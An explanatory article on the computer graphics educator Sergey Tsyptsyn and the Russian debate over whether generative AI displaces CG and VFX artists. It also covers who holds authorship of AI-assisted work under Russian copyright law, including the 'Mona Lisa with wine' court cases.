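# Sergey Tsyptsyn on generative AI, the work of computer graphics artists and authorship

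## Who Sergey Tsyptsyn is and what he writes about

Sergey Tsyptsyn teaches computer graphics and founded CG Event, a Russian conference for graphics professionals, in 2006. He also writes a Russian-language Telegram channel about graphics and artificial intelligence (AI). Computer graphics (CG) are images and animation made with software, including 3D models, animated characters and film effects. Visual effects (VFX) are images that artists add to filmed footage, or changes they make to it, after the shoot. Both trades now have to deal with generative AI, meaning models that produce new images, video, 3D objects, sound or text from a prompt or a reference. The models learn from existing works (their training data), many of which were made by artists.

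People in computer graphics argue about work and credit. The argument about work is about job displacement, a fall in paid work for people in an occupation. Software can automate some of an animator's tasks without causing displacement, so automation and displacement need separate evidence. The argument about credit confuses legal authorship with artistic credit. Copyright law gives legal authorship to the person whose creative work made a piece. Artistic credit is public recognition as a maker, which galleries, studios and audiences can grant or refuse whatever the law says.

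Tsyptsyn has a doctorate in physics and mathematics and worked for years as a researcher. He studied chaotic dynamics, in which systems follow exact rules but tiny initial differences grow until long-range prediction fails, and scientific visualization, which turns numerical data into pictures. He then wrote *Understanding Maya*, a multi-volume book about a program that studios use for 3D animation. His speaker biography describes the book as the only Russian-language monograph on 3D animation, and Tsyptsyn as an "educator and evangelist" with a wide view of AI. Speaker biographies are promotional, so this praise is weak evidence. He also taught. In Cerebro's *Sergei Tsyptsyn interview* (March 2009), he described a course that used Cerebro's project management software to upload and play the material it produced. More recently he founded The Hub, a series of IT meetings held every Friday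 in Limassol, Cyprus.

### CG Event and the labour market of 2017

*The second CG Event will be hosted in Kiev on May 25* (2013) lists the conference's topics as animation, film effects, computer games and architectural visualization, with the film *Metro* as the year's main case study. The studio MainRoad Post was to explain how it simulated huge amounts of water for the film, and the effects company CGF was to talk about pre-production. By July 2017 the conference had reached its twenty-first edition, according to St Petersburg Polytechnic's *ХХI конференция по компьютерной графике «CG Event -2017»*. It went to three cities that year. About 1,000 people came to the Kyiv edition in September, according to Room 8 Studio's *Summing Up CG Event, Kyiv*, and the studio's recruiters came to look for artists.

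Ahead of the conference's Moscow edition in December 2017, Parovoz Studio (2017), a Russian animation company, announced that its chief executive, Anton Smetankin, would take questions at a round table called "HR War 2017: Specialists Deficit Meets Money Deficit and Jobs Surplus". The company already used the conference's Vacancies Wall, and this time it was also sending its HR director to an "HR Bar", where visitors could ask about openings.

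The round table's title refers to a deficit of specialists and a surplus of jobs, which both mean that studios had more vacancies than people able to fill them. Such a shortage normally raises pay, but studios that are also short of money have to compete for the same few people with whatever else they can offer. The announcement is weak evidence, though, because it includes the organisers' question but no answers, and employers who complain of a shortage often mean that they can't find enough people at the wage they want to pay.

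There is also some material on the employees' side. Room 8 Studio's *Recap* of the Moscow edition, which drew over 500 professionals, lists burnout among artists as one of the three most popular topics, along with unique style and current trends. At the same edition, Andrey Evdokimov, an animation supervisor at Parovoz, spoke about working as a supervisor in Scotland and how production there differed from production at home.

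Two years later the organisers were still promoting the conference as a place to find staff and jobs. St Petersburg Polytechnic's *Конференция по компьютерной графике CG EVENT 2019* reproduces their description, in which they called the staffing question "a symbol of the time" and advised job-seekers to come and talk to people instead of running to a recruitment agency. So in the last years before image generators came into general use, the trade's public worry was that it had too few trained people for the work, which is close to the reverse of the worry about job displacement.

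### How a 3D shot comes together

An example shot can show what a generator could take over in the production pipeline, the sequence of specialist steps that turns an idea into finished shots. In this example, a six-legged lizard runs across a kitchen table, stops at a plate and looks up at a human actor. The shot lasts four seconds, which is 96 images at cinema's usual 24 frames a second.

A concept artist draws the lizard first. The artist decides how the middle legs attach, how heavy the animal looks and whether the audience should like it, then draws front, side and back views for the next person who works on it. Image generators fit easily into this stage because a sketch only has to persuade a director, and nobody has to animate it.

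Next a modeller builds the lizard as a mesh, a surface of many thousands of small polygons. The mesh has to bend as well as look right, so the polygons need to run in rings around each knee, eyelid and lip, or the skin will crumple when the animal moves. Some generators now turn a single picture into a mesh. In *Vlady*, the 3D artist alinbolcas started with a friend's AI design for a character and a mesh from the image-to-3D model TripoAI, then spent two full days rebuilding everything by hand in Blender, a free 3D program. The artist concluded that AI helps with 5–10% of a realistic pipeline, all of it at the ideas stage. This is one person's estimate from a weekend project in Blender 4.5, released in 2025, and the figure may be different with newer generators.

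Texturing gives the surface its colour and feel. The artist cuts the lizard's skin along seams, flattens it like orange peel, then paints flat images that the software wraps back around the body. One image holds colour and another shininess. A third, the normal map, makes light fall as if the scales stood out from the skin, so the artist doesn't have to model each one. Image generators can supply some of these flat images.

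Then a rigger puts a skeleton inside the mesh and decides how strongly each bone pulls on each point of the skin. A point on the lizard's knee might follow the thigh at 60% and the shin at 40%:

new position = 0.6 × (where the thigh would carry the point) + 0.4 × (where the shin would carry it)

If the weights are wrong, the knee collapses like a bent hose. The 3D generator Meshy, for instance, offers automatic rigging, but Stop AI Deception, a website that ranks such tools, warns against using a rival product, Krea, for complex characters.

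The animator poses this skeleton at key moments, and the software fills in the frames between them. The animator has to invent a gait for the six legs, since no living lizard walks that way, and decide how long the creature hesitates at the plate, because a few frames more or less will change whether it looks afraid or greedy. If the creature speaks, its mouth shapes also have to match the sounds, which is called lip sync. Evdokimov taught a master class on lip sync at the 2017 conference.

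A lighting artist then sets up virtual lamps that match the real ones in the kitchen, and a program called a renderer calculates, pixel by pixel, how light bounces around the scene in all 96 frames. The software company Chaos, which makes the renderer V-Ray, presented its news at the Moscow conference every December. In 2017 it planned a master class there on rendering with graphics cards, according to Chaos' *CG Event Moscow 2017*.

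The last step is compositing, in which an artist lays the rendered lizard over the filmed kitchen, adds its shadow on the table and matches the camera's grain. AI tools are already used at this step. The director Sergey Grey described one case to Russian state television, as Kondratyeva (2026) reported in August in *Режиссер Грей*. Grey's crew shot a sunset beach scene in a studio with a concrete floor. Crews used to truck in real sand so that the floor would blend with the virtual beach. Now neural networks replace the floor in the footage. In this case, the people who carried sand lost work, and if anything the job moved towards the computer.

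In all of these examples, a generator helps with one step and the rest of the sequence remains. A video generator can skip the whole sequence. Someone types a description of the lizard, perhaps adds a reference picture, and gets four seconds of finished video with no mesh, skeleton or lights behind it. This makes small changes harder. If the director wants the tail slightly lower, an animator in the ordinary pipeline lowers it by a few degrees and renders the shot again. Generated video has no 3D model to adjust, so somebody has to write another prompt or edit the frames directly, and hope that the rest of the shot stays the same.

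How much this matters depends on who will be picky about the result. Alexander Gorokhov of CGF, the company from the *Metro* case study, wrote in November 2026 that viewers would not find a single fully generated shot in CGF's projects. His piece is titled *Seedance 3.0 и новые нейросети меня не волнуют. И вот почему* (roughly, "Seedance 3.0 and the new neural networks don't worry me, and here's why"; Seedance is a video generator). CGF does use AI, including in-house tools that it trains on its own projects. One of them takes raw green-screen footage, for which everyone on the team imagines a different background, and produces a rough version of the scene. The result isn't good enough for cinemas, but a supervisor can send it to a colleague instead of a long message. Gorokhov has a studio to promote, but he is specific about which images reach the screen.

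Generated work does reach the screen where nobody will look closely. Zhanna Tsybryaeva, who runs a plasticine animation studio in Nizhny Novgorod, still has the main characters of historical cartoons made by hand but uses neural networks to help with the crowds. A recent film about the city's volunteer army needed more than two hundred background figures, and Tsybryaeva estimated in VSE42.RU's *Пластилин против нейросетей* (2026) that sculpting every one would make a short film take years.

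In the most extreme case, a blogger on the Telegram channel derplearning described in *Claude Code* (2026) making a five-minute music video about a murderous Slavic mermaid from one written prompt, a couple of generations in the music generator Suno and $10–20 of computing. The blogger reported doing nothing by hand, which left none of the usual production pipeline, and cheerfully called the set-up a slop conveyor.

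Large studios report big savings as well. According to the headline of Moskva 24's *«Союзмультфильм» сократил трехлетнюю работу до четырех месяцев благодаря ИИ* (2026), the animation studio Soyuzmultfilm used AI to cut three years of work to four months. The project was an adaptation of books by Yulia Ivanova. That total doesn't show which steps became shorter, or whether the studio needed fewer people or made more films with the same staff.

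### The Telegram channel

Tsyptsyn's channel is called *Метаверсище и ИИще*. The Russian suffix *-ище* suggests something huge and slightly monstrous, so the name means roughly "The Great Big Metaverse and the Great Big AI". The metaverse, a shared virtual world that technology companies were promoting in the early 2020s, was also the theme of an online edition of the conference. 80 Level's *Don't Miss CG Event Metaverse This December* advertised about a hundred presentations for that edition. According to his speaker biography, the channel covers AI, graphics, digital people, the digitization of the world and "other cyberpunk topics".

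In the last week of February 2026, derplearning forwarded a typical Tsyptsyn post. He opened by announcing that "the gasket between monitor and chair", an old Russian IT joke about the user, is no longer needed. Someone had built an agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool in which a model writes and runs software, and the agent had worked through a YouTube tutorial and then made doughnuts in Blender. Tsyptsyn noted that the learning took an hour and that the agent wrote its own connector to Blender, then ran it in a loop to improve the result. He wrote that with so many tutorials online, agents no longer need "the leather ones", slang for humans, who are so slow at producing code, 3D, 2D and interfaces. Derplearning's readers reacted with twenty hearts and six clown faces.

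A video generator produces finished pixels, while an agent that operates Blender produces an ordinary Blender scene, with a mesh and materials that a person can open and correct. The director's small change is therefore no longer a problem. The pipeline remains, but software does the artist's job within it. The same post quotes the agent's maker on computers where copies of Claude Code can also use the game engine Unreal and ComfyUI, a program for running image generators.

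A doughnut is an easy test, however. Many Blender beginners start with one, and tutorials go through it click by click. It needs modelling, texturing, lighting and rendering, but no skeleton or performance, which are the parts of the lizard shot where an hour of YouTube would help least.

One post cannot show how the channel divides between news, tests of tools and opinion. The February post mixes news with opinion. Tsyptsyn passed on another person's experiment with a link to the source, and added his own judgement about humans. Informal posts like this record a view on a particular date, in a genre that rewards speed and exaggeration. The post is good evidence that the experiment impressed him. It is much weaker evidence that he expected 3D artists to lose their jobs, because the line about "the leather ones" is at least half a joke, and he may have changed his mind since.

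## Whether generative AI replaces CG artists, and which skills keep their value

In a February 2026 post that derplearning forwarded, Tsyptsyn jokes about redundant humans on the grounds that an agent can learn a task from an online tutorial and that people work slowly. He does not name any occupation he expects to shrink, set a date or give artists and studios advice.

Tsyptsyn's conclusion that agents no longer need people doesn't show that studios no longer need artists. An agent that can operate Blender without a person may still need someone to tell it what to make and to notice when the result is bad. The conclusion would extend to studios only if tutorials taught most of what studios pay for, and he doesn't say that.

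The argument about speed may be stronger than an hour spent on a doughnut suggests, because the agent's maker also has an orchestrator, a program that can start more copies of the agent on other computers. A school has to teach every animator it trains, but once one agent has a working connector and a method, copying both to another computer costs almost nothing. Even if the agent learns slowly, its copies could therefore become a cheap workforce.

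The unstated step about tutorials is much weaker. No tutorial explains why a particular director disliked the previous day's version of a lizard, and there is unlikely to be one for a studio's in-house tools.

Someone also has to check the result. The Derplearning blogger likes Claude Code best in areas where reading the code wouldn't help them. A producer who can't tell a good mesh from a bad one might like a Blender agent for the same reason. Buyers will pay for expertise only if they can see the difference or will suffer later from problems such as a character's knee collapsing when it bends.

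### Isaev's forecast and Gorokhov's objection

In August 2026, Roman Isaev, a council member of Russia's Association of Cinema Owners, told the news service NSN that AI could fully replace the computer graphics needed for special effects within six months or a year. Aniseeva reported his forecast for Lenta.ru in *В России оценили возможность замены компьютерной графики искусственным интеллектом* (2026). Isaev said AI already makes effects ten times cheaper than the usual programs and studios do, or even 20 to 30 times cheaper. His deadlines fall at the end of February and the end of August 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

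Isaev's quoted words are milder than the summary of them. He says that AI will replace some departments and optimise things here and there. That would be bad for the people in those departments, but a studio that lost its texturing department would still make computer graphics.

The best argument for the bolder version is that failed attempts cost little. If a shot costs a million roubles from a studio and 50,000 from a generator, the producer can throw away nineteen generated versions and still pay no more than before. A director who wants the lizard's tail lower doesn't need anyone to change it if the tail is already low in one of the twenty versions.

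Whether this works depends on how demanding the director is. Suppose each generated version has a one-in-three chance of meeting any given demand, independently of the others. A director with one demand needs three attempts on average. With three demands the average is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 attempts, and the saving is gone. If a better generator raises the chance to two in three, the average for three demands drops to between three and four. A modest improvement in the generator can therefore make a useless tool worth using, which is a reason to take short deadlines like Isaev's seriously even when today's results look poor.

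The film critic David Shneiderov disagreed with Isaev and said that neural networks can't replace film workers. According to Aniseeva, he cited an American ban on AI-made likenesses of actors and other artists. Such a ban would do little for CG artists who animate creatures such as the lizard.

Gorokhov has a better objection, and it comes from experience with the tools, since CGF began working with machine learning in 2014. He mocks announcements that each new video generator "kills" the previous one, and thinks this arms race has so far had little effect on visual effects in big films. When CGF's specialists send each other generated pictures, one may explain that only a single spot is right, or that the picture shows what to avoid. Using pictures this way requires someone who can recognise the right spot and someone else who can build a whole shot to match it.

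Gorokhov's claim about finished work, though, rules out only shots that AI generated *in full*. It would still hold if software made nearly all of a shot and an artist corrected the shadow. He also concedes that AI at CGF does dull, repetitive production work several times faster than people do. He calls the clean-up in the video generator Kling AI 4.0 delightful, and studios pay people to do that work, which involves removing wires, markers and stray objects from footage. He presents the change as relief from boredom, which it is if the artists still have something else to do, but he gives no staffing figures.

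These uses already go beyond the concept stage. In January 2026, a photo caption in Hogg's *The Evolving Coexistence of Man, Machine and the Art of VFX*, published by an international trade magazine, still described AI as affecting only the concept stage of the workflow. CGF may have been ahead of other studios, so the two sources don't establish a trend.

Isaev and Gorokhov therefore agree that AI takes over some tasks but disagree about how much paid work is left afterwards, which even a long list of those tasks doesn't settle. WN Hub's *Round table* raised the same two questions in Midjourney's early days. It asked games industry staff from four companies which graphics tasks they could already hand to neural networks, and whether the networks would compete with artists.

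Konstantin Ernst, the head of the television network Channel One, suggests a way around Gorokhov's objection. According to Film Pro's *ИИ в игровом кино* (2026), he told a panel in September that good feature films made entirely with AI, without live actors, were one or two years away. The lizard shot is difficult mostly because the creature has to match the light, table and camera of a real kitchen. If a generator makes the kitchen too, there is no footage to match, and the film needs no visual effects in the ordinary sense. Ernst has some relevant experience, though it doesn't yet include a feature film that anyone has paid to see. Channel One uses AI agents at every stage of a project based on the children's radio format *Хрум*, from making images to the crew's internal discussions.

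Studios could settle much of the argument about control from their own records by counting the rounds of director's notes on each shot and the paid hours in each round, then comparing generated and ordinary shots of similar difficulty. If generated shots need more rounds but far fewer hours, Isaev's side is right, even though directors find the process more frustrating.

The share of effects shots in released films that AI generated in full is a useful measure for final quality. Gorokhov puts it at zero for CGF in November 2026. If AI can replace effects graphics completely by August 2027, the share should start to climb quickly around then, at least in films with small budgets. Isaev said only that AI could do the job, so he could still be right if cautious producers delay the rise.

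### What a ninefold saving does to jobs

Soyuzmultfilm has reportedly cut three years of work to four months. This ninefold reduction is in production time, and we can't infer from it how many artists will lose their jobs. Boris Mashkovtsev, the studio's general director, also said in October 2026 that AI had become an integral part of film production, as RT reported in *Глава «Союзмультфильма» Машковцев* (2026).

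The headline in Moskva 24, however, gives only two lengths of time. The amount of paid work also depends on how many people the studio employs and how many films it makes:

paid work per year = films per year × artists per film × months per film

Suppose that thirty artists would have spent 36 months on the Ivanova adaptation, which makes 1,080 artist-months. If the same thirty people finished in four months, they did 120 artist-months of work, and the saving really is ninefold. If the studio put ninety people on the project to finish it quickly, they did 360, and the saving is only threefold. (These crew sizes are invented, because the headline has none.)

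The three-year figure is also uncertain. Nobody makes the same film twice to compare, so it is presumably an estimate or the usual length of such a project. Such projects usually include months of waiting for money and approvals, when animators have no work for AI to replace.

If AI really cuts the work per film ninefold, the same artists would stay employed if the studio made nine films where it used to make one. Cheaper films might find more buyers, but artists' pay is only part of a budget. For example, if a film cost 100 million roubles and 60 million of that went to artists, the artists would now cost about 7 million and the other 40 million would stay the same, for a total of about 47 million. Nine such films would cost about 420 million, so keeping the same artists employed would take more than four times the original spending on animation, not counting the cost of the AI.

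By Isaev's numbers, demand would have to grow even more. If effects become twenty times cheaper, studios need twenty times as many orders to take in the same money. Aniseeva's article also cites a film critic's figure that Russian cinemas' takings rose by 45% this summer compared with last summer, which is strong growth but far less than twentyfold. Television, advertising and games buy graphics too, so cinema takings are only a rough guide to the market.

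More demand would have to come largely from people who don't buy graphics now, as happened in Russian web design. According to ITMO News' *AI is a tool for businesses, not designers*, Russian web design boomed in the 2000s as businesses went online, and demand kept growing in the next decade with new apps and company pages on social media. It grew further after 2015, even though employers wanted fewer original designs and more standardised work, such as an image gallery based on a common template. Employment can therefore grow while the work gets more routine, but that history is less reassuring now because standardised tasks are also the easiest to hand to a generator.

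Tsybryaeva's plasticine films, whose AI-made crowds RT also described in *Руководитель студии Цыбряева* (2026), are the most persuasive Russian example of new demand. Without AI, the film about the volunteer army would probably have had a much smaller crowd or not been made at all. AI may have produced two hundred figures without displacing any sculptors, while the people who made the main characters by hand got a film to work on. The argument is weaker for a large studio that used to pay artists to make its crowds and no longer has to.

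To find out which effect is larger, someone would have to add up artist-months, total pay and finished minutes across Russian studios for each year. If artist-months hold steady while minutes rise steeply, cheaper production is creating enough demand to replace the lost work. Total pay matters too, because a studio can keep all its artists and pay them less. Film credits are a rough public substitute, since anyone can count the films and the artists named in each. But credits often leave people out, and they don't show whether someone worked for a week or a year.

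### What courses promise and what producers ask for

Valeria Remeslo's *Роль медиа в создании образа цифрового художника в эпоху ИИ* (2026) studies how the media shape the image of the digital artist in the age of AI. It compares online schools' encouraging message about what artists should learn with artists' own accounts. Remeslo collected the advertising copy, promised results, and descriptions of skills and career advantages from seven online courses. She also interviewed eight artists about working with AI, training, authorship, style and professional identity.

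The courses promise speed, a portfolio and plenty of demand for the graduate's work. The artists also talk about pressure. Remeslo describes a conflict between the profession's market image and the experience of the people in it, and attributes much of that image to course advertising.

Some of this contrast comes from the choice of material, because course adverts are meant to sell courses and so leave out the pressure. The eight interviews show that some artists feel pressure, but not how common it is or whether AI has reduced anyone's income. The comparison is still useful to beginners, who are likely to see a course advert before they talk to a working artist.

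Speed with software looks like a risky skill to pay for, because it is where Tsyptsyn's agent competes most directly, and the next version of a generator can make tricks learned a few months earlier useless. A polished picture in a portfolio used to be decent evidence that its maker could model and light a scene. Employers now need to know how the applicant made it, and they might reasonably ask the applicant to change it on the spot.

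The producer Artyom Mikhalkov told a St Petersburg panel on 28 October 2026 that the industry lacks specialists, not technology (Film Pro, *ИИ меняет кинопроизводство*, 2026). He wants people who can combine digital tools with traditional shooting, such as an effects supervisor who understands drama, or a camera operator who can work with generated backgrounds and the large LED screens that show a virtual set behind the actors during the shoot. He said that planning mistakes can now make post-production much more expensive. He cited the film *Умка* as a good example of combining methods, because its makers used computer graphics and studio shooting and also watched real bears.

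This shortage is narrower than the one in the title of the 2017 round table, which was about specialists in general. It also fits the lizard shot, where a supervisor who knows why the creature hesitates at the plate can judge twenty generated versions, while someone who only knows Blender's menus can't. But a film needs very few supervisors, so there can be a shortage of them and a surplus of everyone else. If Mikhalkov is right, pay for these mixed roles should be rising faster than pay for modellers and compositors, and the mixed roles should take longer to fill.

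Gavriil Gordeev, general producer of the streaming service Okko, also values expertise, and told the September panel that neural networks had become a powerful tool, but only in the hands of professionals. His examples were script analysis, early budget estimates and help for lawyers, none of which is a CG artist's job. On the October panel he described AI filmmaking as a separate branch with its own infrastructure and specialists. Those specialists may be retrained CG artists or people with no experience of 3D software.

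The screenwriter Ilya Kulikov makes the sharpest distinction between safe and unsafe work. In *Сможет ли ИИ заменить автора?* (2026), he writes that neural networks could push people out of applied fields, especially computer graphics, by taking over the routine craft. In his view, they will never replace the person who decides "what, where and how", because a machine has no emotional experience and so can't tell whether something is funny or moving. This argument favours his own profession. It also overlooks many decisions within the routine work, since an animator who holds a pause for six extra frames is deciding whether a moment is funny. And a generator doesn't need to feel anything if a person picks the funniest of its twenty attempts, although that person then needs the taste Kulikov describes.

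Kulikov also rates AI's writing at three or four on a scale where ten is a strong, mature author, and he thinks AI helps beginners most. But beginners in any creative trade could have a problem, because a tool at level three can help a person at level two and can also do the job a studio would have hired that person for. The dull, repetitive work Gorokhov describes raises the same worry, since it is often what a studio can safely give a newcomer. If studios stop hiring people to clean up footage, in ten years they may have trouble finding the supervisors Mikhalkov describes.

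On the other hand, juniors may not need years of wire removal to develop an eye. Such drudgery teaches patience and attention to detail, but little about drama. A beginner can now make a whole short film with a generator instead of a crew, show it to people and learn from where they laugh. Nobody has had time to find out whether someone trained this way could then supervise the lizard shot, with a real kitchen and an impatient director.

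If AI is making it harder for beginners to enter the industry, the share of studio vacancies open to people without experience should fall, and so should the ratio of junior to senior names in effects credits. The fair test of the courses is to compare what graduates earn a year later with what similar artists who didn't enrol earn. The slowest test would be to follow people who got their first studio job in 2026 and count how many become supervisors, and how many of those supervisors had ever cleaned up a shot by hand.

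## Who is the author of work made with AI, and how Russian artists receive it

People arguing about AI art often mix up three questions: whether a company may train a model on artists' work without asking them, who owns what the model produces, and whether a person who directs a model is an artist. Someone can think the training was wrong and still admire a film a director made with the model. Tsyptsyn's February 2026 post about the Blender agent doesn't address any of these questions, so it doesn't show what he thinks about copyright.

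Russian judges have had to deal with ownership, though, and two Moscow courts gave opposite answers about the same pair of pictures.

### The Mona Lisa with wine

The designer Artem Pozdnyakov used AI to make "Mona Lisa with wine" and "Statue of Liberty with wine". He sued an entrepreneur who had put both images on clothes and thermal mugs, seeking compensation, the legal news agency RAPSI reported in *Суд проверит, защищается ли авторское право на нейросетевую "Джоконду с вином"* (2026). He said he had bought the source photographs first, according to the newspaper Vechernyaya Kazan's *Московский суд отказал в защите авторских прав на изображения от ИИ* (2026). He then changed the Mona Lisa's expression and hair and added accessories and background details. In the other picture, he replaced the torch with a wine glass and altered the surroundings.

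Moscow's Presnensky District Court rejected Pozdnyakov's claim. *В Москве суд не признал творчеством сгенерированную Мону Лизу с вином* (Akinina, 2026) quotes the court's description of giving commands to AI as "simple mechanical actions" of a purely technical kind. The court didn't consider refining the commands creative either. But Moscow City Court confirmed Pozdnyakov's authorship and ordered the entrepreneur to pay him 50,000 roubles, a little over $600, as RAPSI reported on 24 August in *Суд защитил автора "Моны Лизы с вином" в споре об использовании нейросетей* (2026).

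The sum is small, but Realnoe Vremya's *‘The legal system won’t protect here’* cites an expert estimate that total rewards for works created by AI will reach about 15 billion roubles.

Under Article 1257 of Russia's Civil Code, the author of a work is the person whose creative labour produced it. Article 1228 excludes anyone who gave only technical, organisational or financial help, or who merely supervised. The author must be a human being, so an AI model cannot be one. Tatyana Rudenko (2025) calls this approach anthropocentric in *Правовые аспекты использования искусственного интеллекта в музыкальной сфере*. If Pozdnyakov wasn't the author, the new parts of the pictures probably had no author, and anyone could have reproduced them.

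The district court's best argument is the exclusion of supervisors from authorship. If Pozdnyakov had told a human illustrator to give the Mona Lisa new hair and a glass of wine, the illustrator would normally be the author and Pozdnyakov only a client. Replacing the illustrator with software adds nothing to what Pozdnyakov did. But a client whose instructions fix most of what the picture looks like may well be a co-author, so the answer should depend on the instructions. The claim that giving commands is mechanical would also rule out film directors, who work largely by giving commands but whom Article 1263 counts among a film's authors.

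Guidance from Russia's Supreme Court helps Pozdnyakov more. According to a 2019 resolution of its plenum, footage from an automatic surveillance camera has no copyright because nobody did anything creative. In other cases, judges should presume that a work was made creatively until somebody proves otherwise. An entrepreneur who copies an AI image therefore has to show that its maker contributed nothing creative, which is hard if the maker kept the drafts.

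One appeal ruling doesn't settle the law, however, because other Russian judges don't have to follow it. In early August, ComNews (2026) observed in *Суд не признал объектом авторского права изображения, созданные с помощью искусственного интеллекта* that there was no settled practice in such cases. The outcome also doesn't show whether Pozdnyakov won because of his particular edits or because writing prompts is enough.

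### One prompt, many edits or a rebuilt mesh

Someone who types "a six-legged lizard looking up from a plate" into an image generator and keeps the first picture has a weak claim to authorship. Copyright doesn't cover ideas, so anyone may draw a six-legged lizard, and this user didn't decide how the middle legs attach or what the face looks like.

A longer prompt helps a user claim authorship only if the user's own choices appear in the result. The derplearning blogger's prompt for a mermaid video was fairly specific. The blogger asked for a rock band like Nightwish and a tall blonde singer with an otherworldly look, who should move like Plavalaguna, the alien opera singer in *The Fifth Element*. Much of this description borrows from other people's work. The blogger also joked that the job took no mental effort either, and a defendant in a copyright case could cite that remark against a claim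 of authorship.

Defenders of prompting can reply that photographers only press a button and still get copyright. Photographers usually also choose where to stand, what to leave out and when to press, so the comparison is a good argument for a prompter who makes similar choices, but mostly not for one who keeps the first result.

A long series of selections and edits is closer to Pozdnyakov's case. If the user picks one of four lizards in each of ten rounds, and each round builds on the previous choice, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible routes to a final picture. Someone clicking at random also follows one of these routes, so their number doesn't prove creativity. A judge would learn more from a note asking for greedier-looking eyes, followed by versions with that change.

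The compiler of a collection also has rights in the choice and arrangement of its material under Article 1260. A user who picks forty generated pictures of lizards for a book might therefore have rights in the selection, even if none of the pictures has an author.

Reworking a generated base by hand in 3D protects only what the artist creatively changed, though it looks like the safest case. The Blender artist who spent two days rebuilding an AI mesh did far more work than most prompters, but much of that kind of work is technical, such as making sure that a knee bends properly. Changing the lizard's proportions or animating its pause at the plate would count for more, even if it took an hour. A competitor who copied only the untouched generated design might not infringe anything.

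Authorship is also hard to prove. Artists could once open the Blender file to show who had made a model. Agents like the one in Tsyptsyn's post also produce Blender files, so the file alone is now weaker evidence of human work. Dated intermediate versions with a director's notes would be better evidence, although an agent could produce those too.

Even an undisputed author may not own the result. Under Article 1295, the employer normally holds the exclusive right to a work that an employee makes as part of the job. A modeller can therefore be the lizard's author and have no say in whether it is printed on a mug. Article 1263 lists the director, the screenwriter and the composer as the finished film's authors, plus the production designer if the film is animated. Animators and modellers aren't on the list, and their omission long predates generative AI.

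### The name missing from Sorokin's exhibition

At an exhibition by the novelist Vladimir Sorokin, the gallerist Marat Gelman refused to name Evgeny Nikitin, a poet and digital artist, as co-author of the works. In *Schrödinger's Author*, the philosopher Alexandra Tanyushina writes that the refusal caused outrage in the art world. Critics disputed its legal and ethical grounds and accused Gelman of sacrificing good manners to the market. Tanyushina doesn't explain how Sorokin and Nikitin divided the work or quote Gelman's reasons.

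The legal side depends on that division. Under Article 1258 of the Civil Code, co-authors are people who create a work by joint creative labour. If Sorokin decided every detail and Nikitin typed it in, Nikitin gave technical help. If Sorokin supplied ideas from his fiction and Nikitin wrote the prompts, chose among the results and edited them, then Nikitin has the better claim to the pictures, and it is Sorokin whose authorship looks doubtful. (All this assumes that Russian law applies to the exhibition.)

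If Nikitin had legal authorship, Gelman's refusal couldn't take it away. Under Article 1265, an author can't sell or give up the right to be recognized as the author. But the label has legal consequences, because the person named as a work's author is presumed to be the author until someone proves otherwise. If only Sorokin were named, the burden of proof would fall on Nikitin.

Gelman's best defence on artistic credit would be commercial. Visitors come to see a Sorokin, collectors pay for one, and galleries have long sold famous artists' work without naming the assistants who helped make it. A gallery can also name someone out of generosity when their help was purely technical, so whether it names a helper doesn't show who made the creative decisions.

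Tanyushina traces the market's attachment to famous names back to easel painting. Once pictures were no longer fixed to church walls, people could trade them as objects with their own value, and by the seventeenth century painters in northern Europe were working for buyers they had never met. In the twentieth century, theorists such as Roland Barthes declared the author dead, but dealers kept selling flat pictures by well-known people. She sees the same habit in NFTs, digital certificates of ownership that make endlessly copyable images artificially unique.

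This history explains why a gallery wants a famous name on the wall, but not why it would object to a second one. Collectors and museums have readily bought installations by Ilya and Emilia Kabakov, for example. It is also a little odd to use the death of the author to defend somebody's place on a label. The argument works better as a complaint about how credit is shared. If several people and a program made the pictures, crediting only the most famous person is a poor description of how they were made.

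The publisher, ForkLog, captioned the essay's illustrations "Image generated by DALL·E 3". It credited a program, which can't be an author under Russian law, and didn't name whoever wrote the prompts.

Artists who work with AI gain recognition more easily outside the gallery trade. ForkLog's *Outsourcing Imagination* presents Artem Konevskikh, a programmer who took part in work at the Large Hadron Collider before moving into contemporary art, as an artist without qualification. The MGIMO AI Centre's *International Forum for AI Filmmakers “Generator”* describes a two-day event in Moscow in March 2026 that brought together directors, artists and producers from Russia, France, China, India and other countries. People there can already hold the title of "AI filmmaker", regardless of how a court would treat their films.

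### The artist as curator, and the objections

Alexey Zaitsev (2025) gives the fullest Russian defence of such artists in *Нейросети как инструмент концептуализации и кураторства в экранном искусстве*. Zaitsev teaches in the animation and computer graphics department of VGIK, the state film school in Moscow. He sees the artist as a conceptualizer, who sets the terms of the work, and a curator, who interprets the algorithm's output and selects from it. In his view, the neural network is a tool, and text becomes the artist's main instrument.

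Zaitsev bases his case largely on history. Linear perspective brought mathematics into painting, oil paint let artists correct a picture at any stage, and paint in tubes let the Impressionists work outdoors. Many painters feared photography, but Degas borrowed its way of cropping a scene. Zaitsev argues that each time the artist kept control of the idea and remained the author. He also quotes Walter Benjamin on the real victims of photography, the painters of portrait miniatures, most of whom had become photographers by about 1840. They could still claim authorship after losing their craft, which offers some reassurance to CG artists who are willing to change trades.

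Zaitsev also argues that a network can't be an author itself because it has no emotions, doesn't understand its culture and can't improvise. A painter may add one bright accent at the end because the picture feels unfinished without it, while a network stays within the patterns in its data. This is the weaker half of the paper because, as Zaitsev notes himself, generators start from random noise, so an unexpected accent can turn up by chance. A person then has to notice that it improves the picture and keep it, which supports his idea of the curator better than his claim about improvisation does.

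However, the user doesn't become the author just because the network isn't one, and the district court's view was that nobody was the author. Zaitsev answers that good results take work, since the artist has to train and adjust the network, write detailed prompts and keep comparing the output with the original idea. He thinks an ordinary user usually can't manage the training. This describes how some artists work, but not how the mermaid video was made, and by his standard its maker would have little claim to be an artist.

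Zaitsev assigns the comparing to the artist, but the agent in Tsyptsyn's post improved its own doughnuts, so software did at least some of the comparing. The idea still came from people, since somebody set up the agent and somebody else had recorded the doughnut tutorial. It is unclear whether Tsyptsyn would call either of them the author of the doughnuts.

Anton Logvinov, a games blogger and media producer, defended generative AI in film in July 2026 and criticised its opponents, as PlayGround.ru reported in *Антон Логвинов выступил в защиту генеративного ИИ и раскритиковал противников нейросетей* (2026). He discussed a fan work based on *Star Wars* and a short film by Neill Blomkamp, the director of *District 9*. The examples are well chosen. A fan can't afford an effects studio, so the film may be possible only with a generator. Blomkamp worked as a 3D animator before he directed features,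 and it would be strange to say he stopped being an artist when he changed tools. But he brings a reputation to the work that most users don't have. The fan might deserve artistic credit and still have no right to sell the film, because the *Star Wars* characters belong to someone else.

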